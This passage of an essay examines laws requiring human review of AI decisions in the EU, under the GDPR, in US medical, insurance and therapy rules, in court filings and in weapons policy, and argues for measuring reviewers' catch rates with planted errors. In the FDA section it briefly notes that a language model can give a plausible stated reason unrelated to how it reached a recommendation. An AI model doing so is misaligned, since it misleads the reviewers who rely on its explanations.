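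One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that these standards will set out how providers can comply. They are also the most likely place for a measure of effective oversight, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers must catch in a test.

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic could therefore buy an assistant in July 2028 and use it indefinitely without the oversight features that Article 14 requires. How long such exemptions last will depend largely on whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change. It should, because the old evidence about the assistant's errors may no longer apply.

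The amendment also weakened a duty that already applies. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. Now they have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding, so a clinic could comply by offering a course, regardless of how much its nurses learned.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

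In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court treated this as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone complains. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

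Even under those exceptions, a solely automated decision can't use health data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. A European clinic that let an AI alone decide which patients got urgent appointments would therefore usually need each patient's explicit consent.

Europe's data protection authorities said in draft guidelines in 2017 that an organisation can't avoid the prohibition by having employees rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles (IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*). *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by Spain's regulator, the AEPD, explains that human involvement has to be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record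 how much the reviewer is involved and at what stage.

Taken literally, "all the relevant data" would require a supervisor who relies on an AI's assessment of the risk to a child to read the forty police reports behind it, which is the work the AI was supposed to save. On that reading, Article 22 resolves the dilemma that Relins and Birks describe by requiring careful review.

### The SCHUFA judgment

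The court's judgment concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving unfavourable information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, and it told her the score but would not disclose how it had weighed the factors. SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

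The CJEU disagreed. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". When a lender relies so heavily on a score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision, even though the lender acts later. Otherwise, the CJEU reasoned, companies could avoid Article 22 by dividing the work. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

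The same reasoning could apply when an AI system drafts a decision for a person to approve. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared such systems with credit agencies, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. The case was about a score that one company sent to another, so it is less certain how far the reasoning extends to drafts written and approved within one organisation.

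The judgment focuses on how strongly the AI's output determines the result, which is a better question than whether a person took part. But a high rate of agreement isn't enough to answer it. If an insurer's staff accept 98% of an AI's recommendations, they may be approving without reading, or the AI may be right 98% of the time. Planting errors among the recommendations would help distinguish the two, because staff who also accept 98% of the planted errors have left the decision to the AI.

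Article 22 may still change. The European Commission proposed replacing its prohibition, which has limited exceptions, with a more permissive rule, and the digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected. The first compromise draft by the member states' governments appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 and now have to negotiate with the European Parliament. The existing text applies until an agreement becomes law.

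### What American medicine requires

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions. The professional must also be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

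The FDA interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it reissued in January 2026. The guidance recommends telling clinicians in plain language what data the software uses, how its logic works, how well it did in studies and what its limits are. Software for urgent decisions is unlikely to qualify, because the clinician may have no time to review anything. In a change from the previous version, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.

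The exemption requires that a clinician be able to review the basis for a recommendation, but it doesn't require that anyone do so. An assistant that shows the nurse a patient's medicine list beside its advice on ibuprofen would have a good case for meeting the fourth condition, even if she never looked at the list. A language model can also write a plausible reason that had little to do with how it produced the recommendation. Even if the nurse confirms that the stated reason supports the advice, she can't check whether the model used it.

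The exemption covers only software for professionals, so the FDA could regulate the clinic's assistant as a device if it sent advice about medicines directly to patients. The law has no separate test for generative AI. The FDA consulted outside advisers about devices that use generative AI in November 2024, and about generative AI devices for mental health a year later. Its paper for the first meeting discussed how invented statements and unpredictable output make such devices hard to evaluate.

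Some states require people to make certain decisions. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another qualified professional must decide after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Insurers must also periodically review how well their AI performs, but the law doesn't require them to test the professionals who decide.

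That omission matters because a licensed person can decide without reviewing. In 2023, ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a computer program to help deny more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. California's requirement to consider the patient's history would clearly forbid such short reviews, but a regulator would have to examine the insurer's records to discover them.

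Illinois went further in August 2025 with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. AI may not conduct therapy with clients or make independent therapeutic decisions, and a licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan it generates. Therapists may still use AI for administrative work. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Therabot, which sent its replies before staff read them, would probably be unlawful there if a company offered it as therapy. The law prevents harm from unsupervised chatbots, but it also denies their help to people who can't get a therapist.

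### What courts require of lawyers

A lawyer who files a document in a US federal court certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that its legal arguments have a proper basis, to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The rule long predates language models and applies however the lawyer produced the text. In *Formal Opinion 512* (2024), the American Bar Association advised that how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the AI tool and the task.

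Rule 11 is unusual because the opposing side regularly tests the lawyer's review by reading the filing, and can ask the judge for a penalty if the lawyer didn't check it. A law firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations, so it has a reason to give them time to check. The number of invented citations in court filings shows that the threat of a penalty doesn't ensure careful review, but the opposing side's reading does expose some of the failures.

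### Human judgment over weapons

The US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. It requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. In a 2018 paper for talks in Geneva, the US government explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that human judgment doesn't have to mean manual control of the weapon. A commander could exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to send a weapon, and against which kind of target.

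The directive requires more evidence than most civilian rules do. Weapons must go through realistic tests, operators must have training and controls they can readily understand, and senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. These requirements check whether the weapon does what its commanders expect, which is essential if they make their judgment hours before an attack, but they don't establish whether a judgment made that early is enough.

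No international agreement settles what human review is required either. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to prepare a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

### Which rules test whether review works

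| Rule | What it requires of people | Does anyone test the review? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competent people who can understand, override and stop the system | Not by any set measure, though standards may add one |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Meaningful involvement in significant decisions | Regulators and courts can examine the reviewer's authority and the AI's influence, but don't measure missed errors |
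| FDA exemption | A clinician who can review the basis of a recommendation | No, only whether review is possible |
| California insurance law | A qualified professional who decides on medical necessity | No, though insurers must review the AI's performance |
| Illinois therapy law | A licensed professional who approves treatment plans | No |
| Rule 11 | A lawyer who makes a reasonable inquiry | Yes, after filing, if an opponent or judge looks |
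| Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and operators who exercise appropriate judgment | Partly, through realistic tests of the weapon and training for its operators |

None of these rules sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. Utah's waiver for Legion, the company that renews psychiatric medicines, sets a minimum rate of agreement between physicians and the AI, so physicians who approved everything would help the company meet it.

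Legislators are cautious about this because they write one rule for many kinds of work, and a catch rate that suits messages about painkillers would make no sense for weapons. But a law could require organisations to measure their catch rate without setting a target.

### The objection that oversight policies legitimise bad systems

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. He found that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. He also found that because the policies assume people can do this, governments adopt faulty or controversial algorithms that would otherwise be hard to defend. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar complaint, that too many people treat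 human oversight as "a panacea".

Suppose a regulator would ban the clinic's assistant because of its faulty replies, but allows it because a nurse reviews every draft. Her review prevents some of the harm that sending the drafts unread would cause, but the faulty replies she misses still reach patients and cause harm that a ban would have prevented.

The experiments on reviewers only partly support Green's first point. Physicians in Biro and colleagues' study missed two thirds of the faulty drafts but caught the rest, and by the earlier calculation, a nurse's review can be worth its cost even if she fixes only one error in eight. His second point holds even if reviewers catch some errors, as long as regulators expect them to catch more than they do.

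Green would require the agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to approve the system. This seems better than requiring a reviewer without evidence that the review works. Its main drawback is delay, which also harms people if the existing service is poor.

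### Who gets the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest person, even if that person had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a "moral crumple zone" protects the reputation of the technology and its makers at the expense of its operator. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, in which people had to deal with failures that the automation's design had made hard to understand.

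In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona while its safety driver was looking away from the road. Federal investigators blamed the driver's distraction but also found that Uber had supervised its drivers inadequately. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, which had assigned her to watch a car that seldom required her to intervene.

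The clinic's nurse could end up in the same position. If she has 72 seconds for each of 400 drafts a day, she approves about six faulty replies daily on the figures used earlier, or roughly 1,600 in a 250-day working year. Her name is on all of them, although her manager set the pace. A patient harmed by one could usually sue the clinic as her employer, but the nurse might also face a complaint to her licensing board.

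Laws can spread this responsibility. Article 26 of the AI Act requires the organisation to choose suitable reviewers and support them. The EU's *Product Liability Directive* (2024) treats software as a product, so people injured by a defective program can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

### The case for a named reviewer

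Defenders of human review can accept much of this evidence and still want a named person with real power over the decision. One reason is contestability. Someone harmed by a decision needs a person who will listen, explain the decision and change it if it is wrong. The woman in the SCHUFA case couldn't find out from the company how it had weighed her data, and the lender didn't know. The other reason is the duty of care. A nurse has a professional obligation to her patient and can refuse to send a reply that her manager or the software's supplier would happily approve.

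These are good reasons to have a responsible person, but not all of them require someone to approve every case. A patient can contest a decision afterwards with somebody who hears appeals. But appeals help only people who know that something is wrong. The woman whose discharge summary left out her allergy had no reason to complain, so she needed somebody to check the summary before her doctor relied on it.

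A duty of care is also fair only if the person who owes it can fulfil it. The nurse should answer for approving a draft she had time to check, and the manager who sets her workload for errors that anyone would miss at the pace it requires. A regulator could distinguish these cases by requiring the clinic to plant errors in its drafts and report what share the nurses catch at their actual pace of work. If the share is too low, the clinic would have to slow the pace or withdraw the assistant.
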